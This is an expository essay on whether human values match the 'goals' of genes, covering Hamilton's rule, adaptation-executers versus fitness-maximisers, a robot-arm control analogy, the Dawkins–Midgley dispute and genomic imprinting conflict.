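# Do Human Values Match the Goals of Our Genes?

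## What does it mean to ask whether our values match our genes' goals?

Natural selection shaped the human brain along with the rest of the body, and so it shaped what people want. A gene variant becomes more common over generations when its carriers leave more offspring than other people do. Biologists often describe this as though genes had goals, above all making more copies of themselves. People want food, company, love, status and the welfare of their children, and few think about how common their genes become. Asking whether these two sets of aims match involves biology, psychology and ethics, and much of the disagreement comes from people using "goal" and "value" in different senses.

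Suppose a couple have sex for pleasure and closeness, and use contraception because they don't want a baby, at least this year. In biologists' shorthand, their genes' "goal" is to get copies of themselves into the next generation, and protected sex makes no copies. The couple's desire for sex exists because, for as long as people had no reliable contraception, those who felt it tended to have children.

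The word "want" means something different in the two answers. The couple's wish for closeness is a preference that they feel and that can guide their choices. Genes have no such preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, talk of selfish genes trying to spread is a metaphor, and genes don't literally try to do anything. A gene's goal is therefore only the outcome for which selection favoured it, described as if the gene wanted that outcome. The gap is between the effect the couple's desire has tonight and the effect that made such desires common, not between the couple and a second party with other plans.

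### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

Genes come in rival versions, which geneticists call alleles. When biologists speak of a gene "for" some behaviour, they mean a version that makes the behaviour somewhat more likely; upbringing and circumstance still count. Suppose that a share x of the population carries one version, that its carriers leave f offspring on average, and that the population as a whole averages F. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model that Rubin uses in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), the share then changes at the rate

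x(f − F).

The version spreads if f is above F and dwindles if f is below F. For example, if its carriers have three children each, it spreads in a population where the average is two but dwindles in one where the average is four.

Fitness is expected reproductive success, measured by how well a heritable variant gets into the next generation compared with alternative variants. Luck doesn't change expected success, so a healthy woman who dies childless in a landslide at twenty does not have low fitness as a result.

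A variant can also spread through its bearer's relatives. A sterile worker bee, for example, has no offspring and spends her life tending her mother's. The biologist William Hamilton gave the general explanation in 1964. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes, so a variant that inclines its bearer to help relatives can gain more copies through them than it loses through the bearer. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness to measure an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives, with the effect through relatives weighted by how closely related they are.

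Inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate. It counts the offspring an individual causes rather than the offspring it has, as Rubin explains using a case like this one. Suppose Anna has three children, one of whom she would not have had without her sister's help, and her own help lets her sister have one more child than she otherwise would. Hamilton's method subtracts the child due to the sister, which leaves two, and then adds the extra child Anna caused her sister to have, multiplied by one half, the discount for sisters. Anna's inclusive fitness is therefore two and a half, not three or three plus all her nieces and nephews.

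Hamilton's rule applies the same idea to a single kind of help. A variant that disposes its bearer to help will spread when

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, as it is for parent and child. For a grandparent and grandchild it is 1/4, and for full cousins 1/8.

Now suppose a woman gives up having two children to help her brother. Here c is 2 and r is 1/2, so four extra nieces and nephews only break even, since 1/2 × 4 = 2. She needs more than four to come out ahead. If she helps a cousin instead, the break-even number is sixteen. A reader of Goetz's *Uncategories and empty categories*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, used the brother's case to show how much a vow of celibacy would have to help the rest of the family to give a genetic advantage. The biologist J.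 B. S. Haldane had the same arithmetic in mind when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

In one of Rubin's formulations, relatedness, r, is the chance that the recipient carries the helping variant given that the helper carries it, minus the chance given that the helper does not. This differs from the total amount of DNA two people share, which is large even between strangers. Where individuals meet at random, the two chances are equal, so r is zero and the helping variant loses c without any gain to offset it. For helping to be favored, help has to reach other carriers more often than it would by chance, which happens most commonly within families.

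The proof of Hamilton's rule needs some non-trivial assumptions, and biologists still argue over how widely inclusive fitness applies. But the rule doesn't require organisms to do the arithmetic themselves. When biologists call the worker bee's behaviour altruistic, they mean that it leaves her with fewer offspring and another individual with more. Rubin states explicitly that the label implies neither morality nor intention.

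### Two answers to "why"

Why did the couple have sex? "Because they desired each other" is a proximate explanation, which describes how a mechanism, here desire and the anticipation of pleasure, produces behaviour. "Because people with such desires left more descendants" is an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason selection favoured that mechanism. Biologists usually credit the distinction to Ernst Mayr. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer distinction, with four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual's lifetime, how it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved.

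Both answers about the couple are true, and they do not compete. It is a mistake to treat the ultimate explanation as a deeper motive, as if the couple really wanted a baby. Altruism is the standard example. A mother who sits up all night with a sick child raises her inclusive fitness, but that does not make her care disguised self-interest. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the fitness benefit is instead a reason to expect real care. If looking after one's children increases fitness, parents who really care about them will probably leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to, so selection could well produce parents who really care. Whether a motive is selfish also doesn't determine its effect on fitness. Parents who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own lower their fitness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and can expect few favours in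 return. A man who cares only about himself may father a dozen children.

An ultimate explanation is also about the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* distinguishes adaptations from adaptive traits. A trait is an adaptation if selection built it because it solved a problem for the organism's ancestors, and it is adaptive if it raises its bearer's fitness now. The couple's sexual desire can be an adaptation without being adaptive that evening. Anyone who says that a want "serves the genes" therefore needs to say what period they mean.

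### Ends and means

Philosophers distinguish between terminal values, which are things an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things it values because they lead to something else it values. Most people value money instrumentally and their family's company at least partly for its own sake. A felt preference can be either. The couple's enjoyment of each other looks terminal, while their wish to get to the pharmacy before it closes is instrumental.

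The same thing can be an end in one ordering and a means in another. One person who replied to Goetz wrote that he wanted happy grandchildren because they would probably make him happy, and that he did not want to be happy in order to have more grandchildren. In his own reasons, happiness is terminal and grandchildren are instrumental. An ultimate explanation reverses this order, since a capacity for happiness could spread only if people who had it tended to leave grandchildren. Much of the disagreement is about whether this second ordering is one of *values* or only of causes.

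### Three questions that people run together

"Do our values match our genes' goals?" can mean any of the following:

1. Does the behaviour raise fitness?
2. Does anything in the agent represent fitness?
3. Does the agent value fitness for its own sake?

To represent a thing, in the sense that matters for the second question, is to carry an internal state that stands for the thing and to use that state as such in choosing or controlling behaviour. A brain can manage a great deal without doing this for fitness. Many birds have an innate tendency to care for whatever young are in their nest. In an ordinary year those young are the bird's own, so the feeding raises its fitness. Cuckoos give the mechanism away: a bird that finds a cuckoo chick in the nest goes on feeding it, which suggests that it responds to a chick in the right place and not to kinship, let alone to the spread of its genes.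 The answers for the bird are yes, no and no. (Goetz makes a similar point about people by way of a computer that calculates only numbers and yet moves a robot arm.)

Suppose a geneticist calculates how many extra descendants he could expect from donating to a sperm bank, finds the number alarming, and stays at home. He represents something very close to fitness and uses it in his decision, but as a reason against donating. The answers for him are no, yes and no. Reluctance like his seems to be common. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, point out that large numbers of men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay their donors. The couple in the original example are in much the same position, since they know what leads to a baby and use that knowledge to prevent one.

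People for whom the third answer is yes are harder to find, but they could exist. A man who has read Hamilton might decide that spreading his own genes is the only thing worth living for. He might then give up having two children so that a cousin can have four more, because he misremembers the relatedness of cousins as 1/2, which is the figure for siblings. The correct figure is 1/8, so the cousin's four extra children count as 1/8 × 4, or half a child of his own, against the two he gave up. He represents fitness and values it for its own sake, but his choice lowers it.

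If the answer to the second question is no, the answer to the third is also no, because an agent can hardly value something it has no way of representing. Otherwise, evidence on one question settles little about the others. For example, people in wealthy countries who can afford more children tend to have fewer. This bears directly on the first question, but it could also be true of people who cared about their genes and miscalculated how to spread them.

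The main positions differ partly over which question matters most. Goetz holds that the terminal values that human behaviour implements all concern allele frequencies, so anything people consciously value is at most instrumental. Several of his readers reply that values belong to minds, that evolution has no mind, and that the cause of a want does not determine what it is for. Another doubts that a tangle of neurons will divide cleanly into ends and means, but thinks the distinction still refers to something. Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", meaning that they run mechanisms that selection favoured in the past, whether or not those mechanisms raise fitness now. They contrast this with what they call fitness teleology, the view that human behaviour naturally tends towards as much reproduction as possible.

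One of Goetz's critics addresses which should count when our values conflict with our genes' goals. He says that he has no commitment at all to reproductive efficiency, and that learning where his values came from does not give him one. Goetz grants that he has feelings he enjoys, and that some of his values diverge from those of his genes. He denies only that these are terminal.

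## Can behaviour serve fitness if nothing in the agent represents it?

A bird that feeds whatever chick it finds in its nest usually raises its own fitness, even though nothing in its brain represents fitness. In the LessWrong comments on *Uncategories and empty categories*, Goetz and a critic argued about whether people are in the same position. The critic wrote that evolution was not a very careful designer, and that the procedures our brains use to turn information into decisions compute nothing resembling inclusive fitness except by coincidence.

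Goetz thought this was plainly wrong. He replied that one might as well complain that the computer controlling a robot arm computes nothing resembling arm motions, because it only computes numbers. Those numbers go to the motors that move the arm. He wrote that our cognitive algorithms likewise maximise inclusive fitness when a human body executes them, and that this doesn't require us or the algorithms to have the concept of fitness.

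The critic's argument comes to this:

1. A brain maximises inclusive fitness only if its algorithms compute something that resembles inclusive fitness.
2. Human brains compute nothing of the kind, except by coincidence.
3. Therefore human brains do not maximise inclusive fitness.

Goetz grants that our brains don't compute fitness but denies that they would have to. With the unstated steps filled in, his own argument runs:

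1. A machine can reliably bring about an outcome even though nothing in its program resembles that outcome.
2. A body turns a brain's signals into behaviour, much as actuators turn numbers into motion.
3. Natural selection kept the brains whose signals, in the bodies and surroundings of the time, led to more copies of their bearers' genes.
4. Therefore human brains can maximise inclusive fitness without representing it.

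Goetz made the stronger claim that our algorithms do maximise fitness. The critic gave counterexamples from his own week. He ate sugar instead of fish, used birth control, browsed the web when he could have been having sex, and stayed faithful to his fiancée. Goetz then explained that he meant "maximise" loosely, as any optimisation method maximises a complicated function, "unreliably, slowly, not always moving in the right direction". He added that in some cases today our algorithms no longer maximise fitness at all. He also agreed with another reader that a process which maximises fitness can have products that don't, since selection would have nothing left to weed out if every product did.

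Both sides accept that people often act against their fitness and that no part of the brain calculates it. They disagree about whether a system can serve a goal that nothing in it represents, and the robot arm is a good test case.

### A controller, step by step

The controller of an arm can be very simple. It stores a target angle, say 30 degrees, and a sensor at the joint reports the present angle, say 20. The controller subtracts one from the other and multiplies the difference by a fixed number, its gain, which here is 0.5 volts per degree. It sends the result to the motor:

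0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 volts.

If each volt turns the arm by one degree before the next sensor reading, the arm moves to 25 degrees, the controller sends 2.5 volts, the arm moves to 27.5, and so on. The error halves every round and is below a tenth of a degree after seven rounds.

Now a technician connects the motor backwards. The program is unchanged, so when the sensor reads 20 degrees the controller still sends 5 volts, but the arm drops to 15 degrees. That makes the error 15 degrees, so the controller sends 7.5 volts and the arm drops to 7.5 degrees. The error grows by half each round.

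In general, if one volt turns the arm by k degrees, each round multiplies the error by

1 − 0.5k.

With k = 1, the factor is 0.5 and the arm closes in on its target. With the motor backwards, k = −1 and the factor is 1.5, so the arm moves away from its target. The arm can also fail when the motor is wired correctly. If the motor is five times as strong, the factor is −1.5 and the arm swings past 30 degrees by a wider margin each time. You can't tell from the program alone whether the arm will reach 30 degrees, because that depends on the whole loop, which includes the program, the motor, the wiring, the sensor and whatever the arm bumps into.

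The loop can also counteract disturbances that the controller has no information about. If a weight hung on the arm pulls it down by one degree per round, the arm settles at 28 degrees, where a steady 1 volt cancels the pull. No sensor detects the weight. An article in the computing magazine Byte (1979) explained that a control system doesn't need to sense the cause of a disturbance, only the quantity it is controlling.

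That quantity is the sensor's signal, so the same article describes a control system as controlling its input, not its output. The distinction matters when the sensor is inaccurate. If it starts to read ten degrees too low, the controller will move the arm to 40 degrees and hold it there, because the sensor reads 30 at that position.

The controller poses a difficulty for Goetz because it does represent the outcome, if in a very simple way. It stores the number 30, which stands for an angle, and uses it as a target. Byte even compares such a reference signal to an intention. An arm that reaches its target angle therefore shows that numbers can represent motions, but not that a system can bring about an outcome without representing it. The critic could fairly answer that a brain holds no such number for fitness.

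The analogy is easy to repair, though. Suppose the arm holds a lamp, and 30 degrees is the angle at which its light falls on a tray of seedlings. The controller has a number for the angle but none for seedlings, light or growth, and the seedlings still grow. Goetz is therefore right that a system can serve an outcome without computing anything like it. In this version, the angle corresponds to something like a full stomach, which a body can sense and act on, and the seedlings' growth corresponds to fitness.

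### What the arm leaves open

The seedlings do well only as long as the tray stays under the lamp. If the gardener's children move the tray, the controller will keep holding exactly 30 degrees while the seedlings die in the dark. So even though a brain can serve fitness without representing it, we can't infer from this whether a particular brain is doing so now.

The reverse mistake is to judge a mechanism by counting offspring. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objects to treating natural selection as "mere differential reproduction". If a landslide happens to kill most carriers of one gene variant, other variants become more common, but not because of any difference in design. For Symons, calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that its advantage over the alternatives played a significant causal role in producing it. Similarly, a lamp arm is still a device for lighting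 seedlings when the greenhouse is empty, and a street lamp doesn't become one because its light happens to help some seedlings below.

The arm doesn't share the gardener's goal either. She wants tomatoes, but the arm has only a target angle, which is connected to the tomatoes only by her plans and the position of the tray. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, used a screwdriver to make this point in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). The designer of a Phillips screwdriver meant it to turn screws, but the tool won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. A murderer may use it as a weapon, and a child may use it as a chisel. Yudkowsky distinguishes the tool's cause, its shape, its consequences and its meaning to various users, and argues that only the shape is in the screwdriver itself.

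Natural selection has no designer. In place of a designer's plan, Yudkowsky describes a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children, until everyone had the taste for sugar. Goetz uses the example of a robot arm to argue that the values we feel are never terminal, but that conclusion needs an argument about what makes a value terminal, which the example doesn't provide.

### Who gets corrected?

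Goetz argues that what a system optimises depends on what gives it feedback and corrects its errors, and that for human beings this is reproductive success. This argument is better than the example of the arm alone, because it distinguishes fitness from the thousands of other effects of human behaviour, such as carbon dioxide and worn-out shoes.

However, the correction works differently in the two cases. When the arm is ten degrees off, a signal comes back within a fraction of a second and that same arm moves. When a man's desires lead him to leave fewer children than his neighbours, he gets no such signal and keeps the same desires. The only change is that fewer people in the next generation inherit them.

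Selection is also slow. Suppose carriers of a variant leave one per cent more offspring than everyone else, and this multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01 each generation. For the variant to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of about 9,800. That takes some 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25. By comparison, the error in the arm halved with every reading. A brewery, a sugar plantation or a contraceptive can change people's surroundings many times over before selection has a noticeable effect on the people themselves.

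A further difference is that a controller reacts to deviations from a set level and rests once it reaches that level, whereas selection has no set level. Selection depends only on how well a variant's carriers reproduce compared with the average, so the pressure doesn't stop at any amount of fitness. "Feedback" therefore means something rather different in the two cases. Reproductive success corrects a population over thousands of years, but this doesn't imply that any person in it is trying to get closer to a target or would notice missing one.

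People do correct their behaviour within a lifetime. Someone who is cold puts on a jacket, and someone who burnt the rice last time turns down the heat. But they make these corrections in response to warmth and the taste of the rice, and would make them in the same way if they could never have children.

### Adaptation-executers

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby built a research programme on roughly this picture. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe the mind as a set of information-processing mechanisms that natural selection produced in ancestral environments. An adaptation-executer runs these mechanisms, many of which are specialised for a particular kind of problem, such as choosing a mate, learning a language, dealing with family or cooperating.

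Natural selection can only make a mechanism more or less common after the mechanism has acted. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides write that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and fit its behaviour to that situation. When a woman today decides whether to eat a second helping, ten thousand generations of selection have shaped her appetite, but they can't influence her decision any further.

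Tooby and Cosmides hold that the goal "maximise your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Selection would seem to favour a creature that had only this instruction and worked out the rest as it went along, since anything that successfully pursues fitness will by definition have more of it than its rivals.

The instruction "maximise fitness" could not run the lamp arm's controller, which needs a sensor reading and a rule for turning that reading into volts. Fitness can't be read at the time of the choice because the descendants come later, if at all, which also makes it very hard to learn about from experience. It also depends on how many offspring other people leave. Nor does the instruction include a rule for deciding whether to eat the red berries, run from the snake or pick up the crying baby, and what makes a berry a good choice has nothing in common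 with what makes a husband a good choice. Someone would have to add mechanisms such as a liking for ripe fruit, a fear of snakes and a tenderness towards babies, and these would then produce the behaviour without the original instruction.

A human brain can represent fitness and pursue it, so "impossible" is a bit too strong. A geneticist who works out how many descendants a sperm bank could give him has a decent estimate of something close to fitness, and he could make it his goal. But he first needs language, arithmetic and training in genetics, and he needs hunger and fear to keep him alive while he learns them. The argument therefore works against fitness as the one basic drive from which a working animal derives everything else, though an educated adult might still adopt it as an unusual ambition.

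According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on how human wants evolved, animals already had rewards for eating, nest-building and sex by the time hominid brains became capable of general planning. Those brains planned how to get more of the existing rewards, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the animal around a representation of inclusive fitness.

For Tooby and Cosmides, executing adaptations can produce flexible behaviour. They argue that human behaviour varies so much from place to place because the underlying programs are intricate and respond to information, including information from other people. A person who learns to fish by watching an uncle is executing adaptations for learning. But if Tooby and Cosmides are right, she can't bypass all of these mechanisms and consult fitness directly.

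### Doesn't Deep Blue execute instructions too?

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was trying to get good positions, even though it only ever executed instructions. It searched possible continuations, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. Executing instructions was how it maximised that score. By the same reasoning, executing adaptations could be how organisms maximise fitness, and anyone who treats the two as alternatives has confused an explanation of how organisms behave with an explanation of why they behave that way.

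Half of this objection is correct. People can execute evolved mechanisms and maximise something at the same time, so the fact that they execute such mechanisms can't show that they aren't maximising anything. That fact alone is therefore not enough to defend the adaptation-executer thesis.

But Deep Blue's program contained an explicit score for positions, and it compared moves by that score. It could also recognise checkmate and treated it as the best possible result, so winning itself was represented in the program. The parallel claim about people would be that something in the brain scores options by expected fitness, and neither Goetz nor his critic believes that. People do have preferences for sweetness, company, rest and so on. If a person resembles Deep Blue, these preferences are the most likely candidates for the score.

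Suppose the organisers of a chess tournament secretly change the prize rule so that the money goes to the player who gives up their king first. Deep Blue would keep checkmating its opponents and never win any money. Its moves were excellent for winning prize money under the old rule, and IBM may have cared about little else, but the program was never maximising prize money. Nobody could have discovered this just from games played under the old rule, because checkmates and prizes always came together.

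### Pulling the cue and the outcome apart

The tournament suggests a general way to find out what a behaviour depends on, called a perturbation test. We identify the outcome the behaviour usually brings about and a cue that usually accompanies it, then find or create a situation where only one of them occurs and see which one the behaviour follows. For the lamp arm, this would mean moving the tray and watching whether the arm follows it. A cuckoo creates such a situation when it lays an egg in another bird's nest, because the host then has a chick to feed that isn't its own.

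In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported an accidental test of this kind in Western Australia. Males of a large brown jewel beetle there fly in search of females on the ground. People had left short brown beer bottles along the roadside, and the males were landing on them and trying to mate with them. Gwynne and Rentz put four more bottles on open ground and saw six beetles mount them. The males stayed until somebody removed them, and one stayed even while ants were biting his genitals.

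The bottles were brown and shiny like the beetles, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the wing cases do. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted no males. The males followed the cues of colour, shine and texture even though they had no chance of producing offspring with a bottle.

The beetle may have a representation of females that he misapplied to a bottle, or he may respond to brown shiny things and have no notion of females at all. The second account is simpler, but a handful of beetles can't show which is right. The answer doesn't affect the question about fitness, because even a male with a perfectly good representation of females would not be representing descendants, and if he mated with a real female he would never find out whether her eggs hatched.

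The beetle's desire is still an adaptation. Where there were no discarded beer bottles, a male who pursued every large, brown, shiny, bumpy object would have found many females and little else. His ancestors' behaviour therefore served their fitness well, even though nothing in them represented it.

A complete test would also offer the outcome without the cue. For the beetle, that might mean presenting males with a fertile female whose colour and shine are hidden under grey paint. If they ignored her, we'd have much better evidence that they depend on her appearance alone. For humans, Tooby and Cosmides' comparison of prostitution with sperm banks already covers both cases, because protected sex provides only the cue and sperm donation only the outcome.

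Taste is another example. The LessWrong Wiki suggests that if our tastes adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. People's tastes don't change this way, but animals that run short of salt do develop an appetite for it, because their bodies detect the shortage. So behaviour can track a real need quite closely, but how closely depends on what the body can sense, and it can't sense the number of one's descendants.

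### Could they all just be misinformed?

A defender of fitness-maximising can also reply that the claim has always been about *expected* fitness, because actual fitness depends on luck. An organism's expectations can be wrong, and on this view the beetle expects offspring from the bottle. He is like Deep Blue when it loses from a position too deep for it to search, even though it is still maximising.

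"Expects" has lost most of its meaning here, because we can't find the expectation in the beetle, and the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. With enough freedom to invent expectations, one could describe any creature as maximising expected fitness whatever it did, including a monk and a man who jumps off a bridge. By contrast, the claim that males pursue brown, shiny, bumpy things predicts that they'll mount the beer bottle and leave the wine bottle alone, and it would have been wrong if they had done the opposite.

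Biologists can still usefully ask what behaviour would maximise fitness. The answer often predicts very well what animals do, particularly in surroundings like those of their ancestors, where cues are still followed by the same outcomes. It also works as an ultimate explanation, an account of why the behaviour evolved, but it's a mistake to assume that the animal itself expects its behaviour to increase its fitness.

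We can correct a person's false belief by telling them the truth, which we can't do with a beetle. An agent that was maximising its expected fitness under a false belief would change its behaviour once it learnt the truth, just as a gambler who wants money will leave a machine when someone shows him that it's empty. But a couple who use contraception have no false belief to correct. Someone who was maximising only fitness would have no other values to weigh against it, yet *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people regularly trade inclusive fitness off against other values.

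In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky claims that nobody with the deliberate goal of maximising their inclusive fitness would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is probably too strict, since a cookie does little harm and refusing one from a prospective mother-in-law could hurt the chances of a marriage. But he's right that knowing what is in food does little to change our appetite for it. A nutritionist who knows exactly how much sugar, fat and salt a bowl of ice cream contains may well decide not to eat it, but it will still taste good to her if she does.

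## Do genes have goals, and do all of a person's genes share one?

A person can serve her genetic fitness without aiming at it. If anything does aim at it, the usual candidate is the genes themselves, which the biologist Richard Dawkins called selfish in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He used the word to describe effects, not motives. The book defines an entity as selfish if its behaviour raises its own chances of survival at another's expense, and altruistic if it does the opposite. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the example of an oak tree that grows fewer leaves than would be best for it, leaving more light for nearby saplings. An oak can't feel or calculate, but by this definition it is altruistic. Biologists could work out when selection would favour such a tree, for instance if the saplings were its close relatives.

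Selfish genes in this sense often produce unselfish animals. Suppose a gene variant makes mothers feed their young. The young are likely to carry copies of it, and the food keeps them alive. If another variant makes mothers neglect their young, the infants who inherit it tend to die. The first variant therefore spreads at the expense of the second, and mothers evolve to go hungry for their offspring.

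A gene is "for" feeding the young if it makes a difference to that behaviour, even if it doesn't contain the whole behaviour. Dawkins's example is reading, which depends on many genes and several years of school. If one variant caused dyslexia and its alternative didn't, geneticists could still call the alternative a gene for reading. He compares genes to the words of a cake recipe, where changing one word can change the whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to that word.

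### Does the metaphor mislead?

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected in *Gene-juggling* (1979) that it makes no more sense to call a gene selfish than to call an atom jealous. Dawkins replied that scientists often give old words a technical meaning, and asked why she hadn't also told physicists that particles can't have charm. His reply is a good enough answer to her complaint about the word.

Midgley also had a better argument, that a metaphor becomes a usable scientific model only after somebody has said which of its implications to drop. Biologists who talk about "mechanisms" in the body, for example, have dropped the implication that somebody invented them. Everyone agrees that when we call genes selfish, we have to drop the implication that they have conscious motives. But Midgley thought that Dawkins kept relying on it, because otherwise he couldn't get from "genes are selfish" to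 "people are selfish". She quoted a sentence from the start of his book, where he urges us to teach generosity "because we are born selfish".

Dawkins answered that he doubted whether people's emotional nature was fundamentally selfish, and that this wouldn't follow even if their genes did have selfish feelings. He is right that it wouldn't follow, but the same point counts against the sentence Midgley quoted. The selfishness of babies' genes can't show whether babies are born selfish, since genes that are selfish in the same sense make mothers feed their babies. Dawkins's definition is sound, but Midgley caught him slipping from a claim about genes to a claim about people. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for the impatient tone of her earlier article but kept her basic objections.

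Biologists keep using the metaphor because it helps them discover things. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, points out that ecologists find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits in a population as if it could be a fraction, or even a complex number. Similarly, a biologist can get a testable prediction by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do. This is a good reason to use the metaphor to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't justify attributing the model's goal to a person.

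### When can we treat an organism as an agent?

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two versions of this kind of talk, according to Wilson's review of the book. In type 1 agential thinking, biologists treat something that evolved as an agent. For example, they may say that a cactus has the "goal" of surviving and that its spines are a "strategy" against animals that would eat it. In type 2, people treat natural selection itself as the agent, for instance when they say that evolution wanted us to have children. Okasha thinks that type 2 often leads to confusion.

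Even if selection can be described as aiming to maximise fitness, the organisms it produces need not be fitness-maximisers. Okasha finds no general theoretical justification for the claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists need evidence to show that a trait is well adapted. Gardner replies that the theory is meant to identify the agent, normally the individual organism, and its goal, which is inclusive fitness, without guaranteeing that the organism will reach that goal.

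According to Okasha, type 1 thinking is justified only if the organism's traits all evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. A cactus's spines, roots and flowers all help it survive and reproduce, so they can all be explained by a single goal that the cactus is "trying" to achieve.

Some flowering plants have a trait that fails this condition. Besides the genes in the cell nucleus, plants have a few in their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy. Mitochondrial genes usually reach the next generation through seeds, not pollen. In some species, they stop the plant from making working pollen. The plant can then no longer father offspring, but this doesn't reduce the number of mitochondrial gene copies passed on, and it increases that number if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Okasha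 argues that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, though we can describe it as a goal of the genes that cause it.

Wilson objects that a strict reading of the condition would exclude nearly every organism, since a single trait that evolved for some other reason would break the unity. Okasha reads it less strictly, but that makes it hard to say when we have to stop attributing goals to the organism and attribute them to the gene instead. We could also say that the plant tolerates its sterility. In red fire ants, workers with two different versions of a gene called Gp-9 kill queens that have two copies of the same version. A biologist can describe this as one version of the gene eliminating its rival, but Wilson doesn't see why the biologist couldn't describe it as something the workers do.

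People have conflicting aims too. A man who wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette anyway is still an agent. Unity of purpose is therefore a matter of degree in both people and plants.

### Which alleles?

In *Uncategories and empty categories*, Goetz claims that human behaviour implements a utility function whose terminal values are all statements about allele frequencies. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent with one chooses whatever leads to the highest number on average. The frequency of an allele is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If Goetz is right, each of us behaves in a way that favours certain alleles, but he needs to say which ones.

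The obvious answer is the alleles that the person carries. But she has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and they may be different versions, A and B. If the population has only these two versions, their frequencies always add up to one:

p(A) + p(B) = 1.

If her utility function gives both versions equal weight, this part of it comes to 1 whether she has ten children or none. If there is also a third version, C, then

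p(A) + p(B) = 1 − p(C),

and the only thing this gene gives her to aim at is fewer copies of C, which other people carry.

For many genes, everybody has the same version, so its frequency is already 100% and can't rise. The genes behind wants that nearly all people share, such as hunger, are probably mostly of this kind, so Goetz's claim is least informative about the most typical human wants. He could reply that these versions stay universal only because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. That's true, and it explains why the wants persist, but the versions' frequency still can't increase.

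Goetz notices part of the problem. He writes that the terminal values of different alleles are "at odds with each other", and concludes that nearly all of a person's values compete in zero-sum games with other people's. But by his own reasoning, the conflict should also occur inside anyone who carries both A and B. His conclusion about other people is also too strong. Allele frequencies are zero-sum across a whole population, because one allele's share can rise only if another's falls. But two neighbours who dig a well together may both raise more children than others in the valley, so they would have a reason to cooperate even if they cared only about allele frequencies.

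A "utility function" for genes would also have to specify the date at which descendants are counted. A woman with eight children who have one child each has eight grandchildren, and a woman with three children who have four each has twelve. The first is ahead after one generation, but the second is ahead after two. Midgley has a similar objection to treating "maximum genetic fitness" as the aim of selection, which she compares to maximising profits, where the best policy depends on when the accountants do the audit. A biologist can choose a date for a model, but this doesn't show that the women's behaviour implements a function that includes that date.

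Another problem for Goetz is his own example of parents who accept that their son is gay. He says they have overwritten their terminal genetic values with instrumental human ones. If they can do that, their behaviour doesn't implement a utility function made up entirely of the genetic values. He could instead claim only that human behaviour, in past environments, raised inclusive fitness on average. That is much easier to defend, but it doesn't require a utility function.

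### One gene, two copies

Two copies of the same allele can conflict inside one body. Gardner argues that biologists who treat a gene as an agent should mean a physical piece of DNA, not a type of gene with copies in many bodies. His example is genomic imprinting, in which a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from.

Both copies of most genes are about equally active. According to *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants are exceptions, and often one copy is silent. A chemical mark from the egg or sperm determines which copy is silent. To explain this, the biologist David Haig proposed the kinship theory, which applies Hamilton's reasoning to each copy separately.

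Suppose a fetus can draw a little more food from its mother. Doing so would raise its expected number of offspring by 0.1, but it would weaken her, and her later children would have 0.3 fewer offspring in total. Suppose also that these later children will have a different father.

1. The copy that came from the mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each later child as well. The loss through them is 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than the gain of 0.1. Selection therefore works against drawing the extra food when the copy comes from the mother.
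2. The copy that came from the father won't be in the later children, unless the two fathers are related. The loss is zero, so selection favours drawing the extra food when the copy comes from the father.
3. Most genes have the same effect whichever parent they came from. For these genes the later children count at the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, the usual relatedness of half-siblings. The loss is 0.075, so the extra food is just worth taking.

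If a share s of the mother's later children have the same father as the fetus, a later child has, on average, an s/2 chance of carrying the gene copy the fetus inherited from its father and a 1/2 chance of carrying the copy from its mother. Under strict monogamy s is 1, so the two chances are equal and the theory predicts no conflict, as *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* notes.

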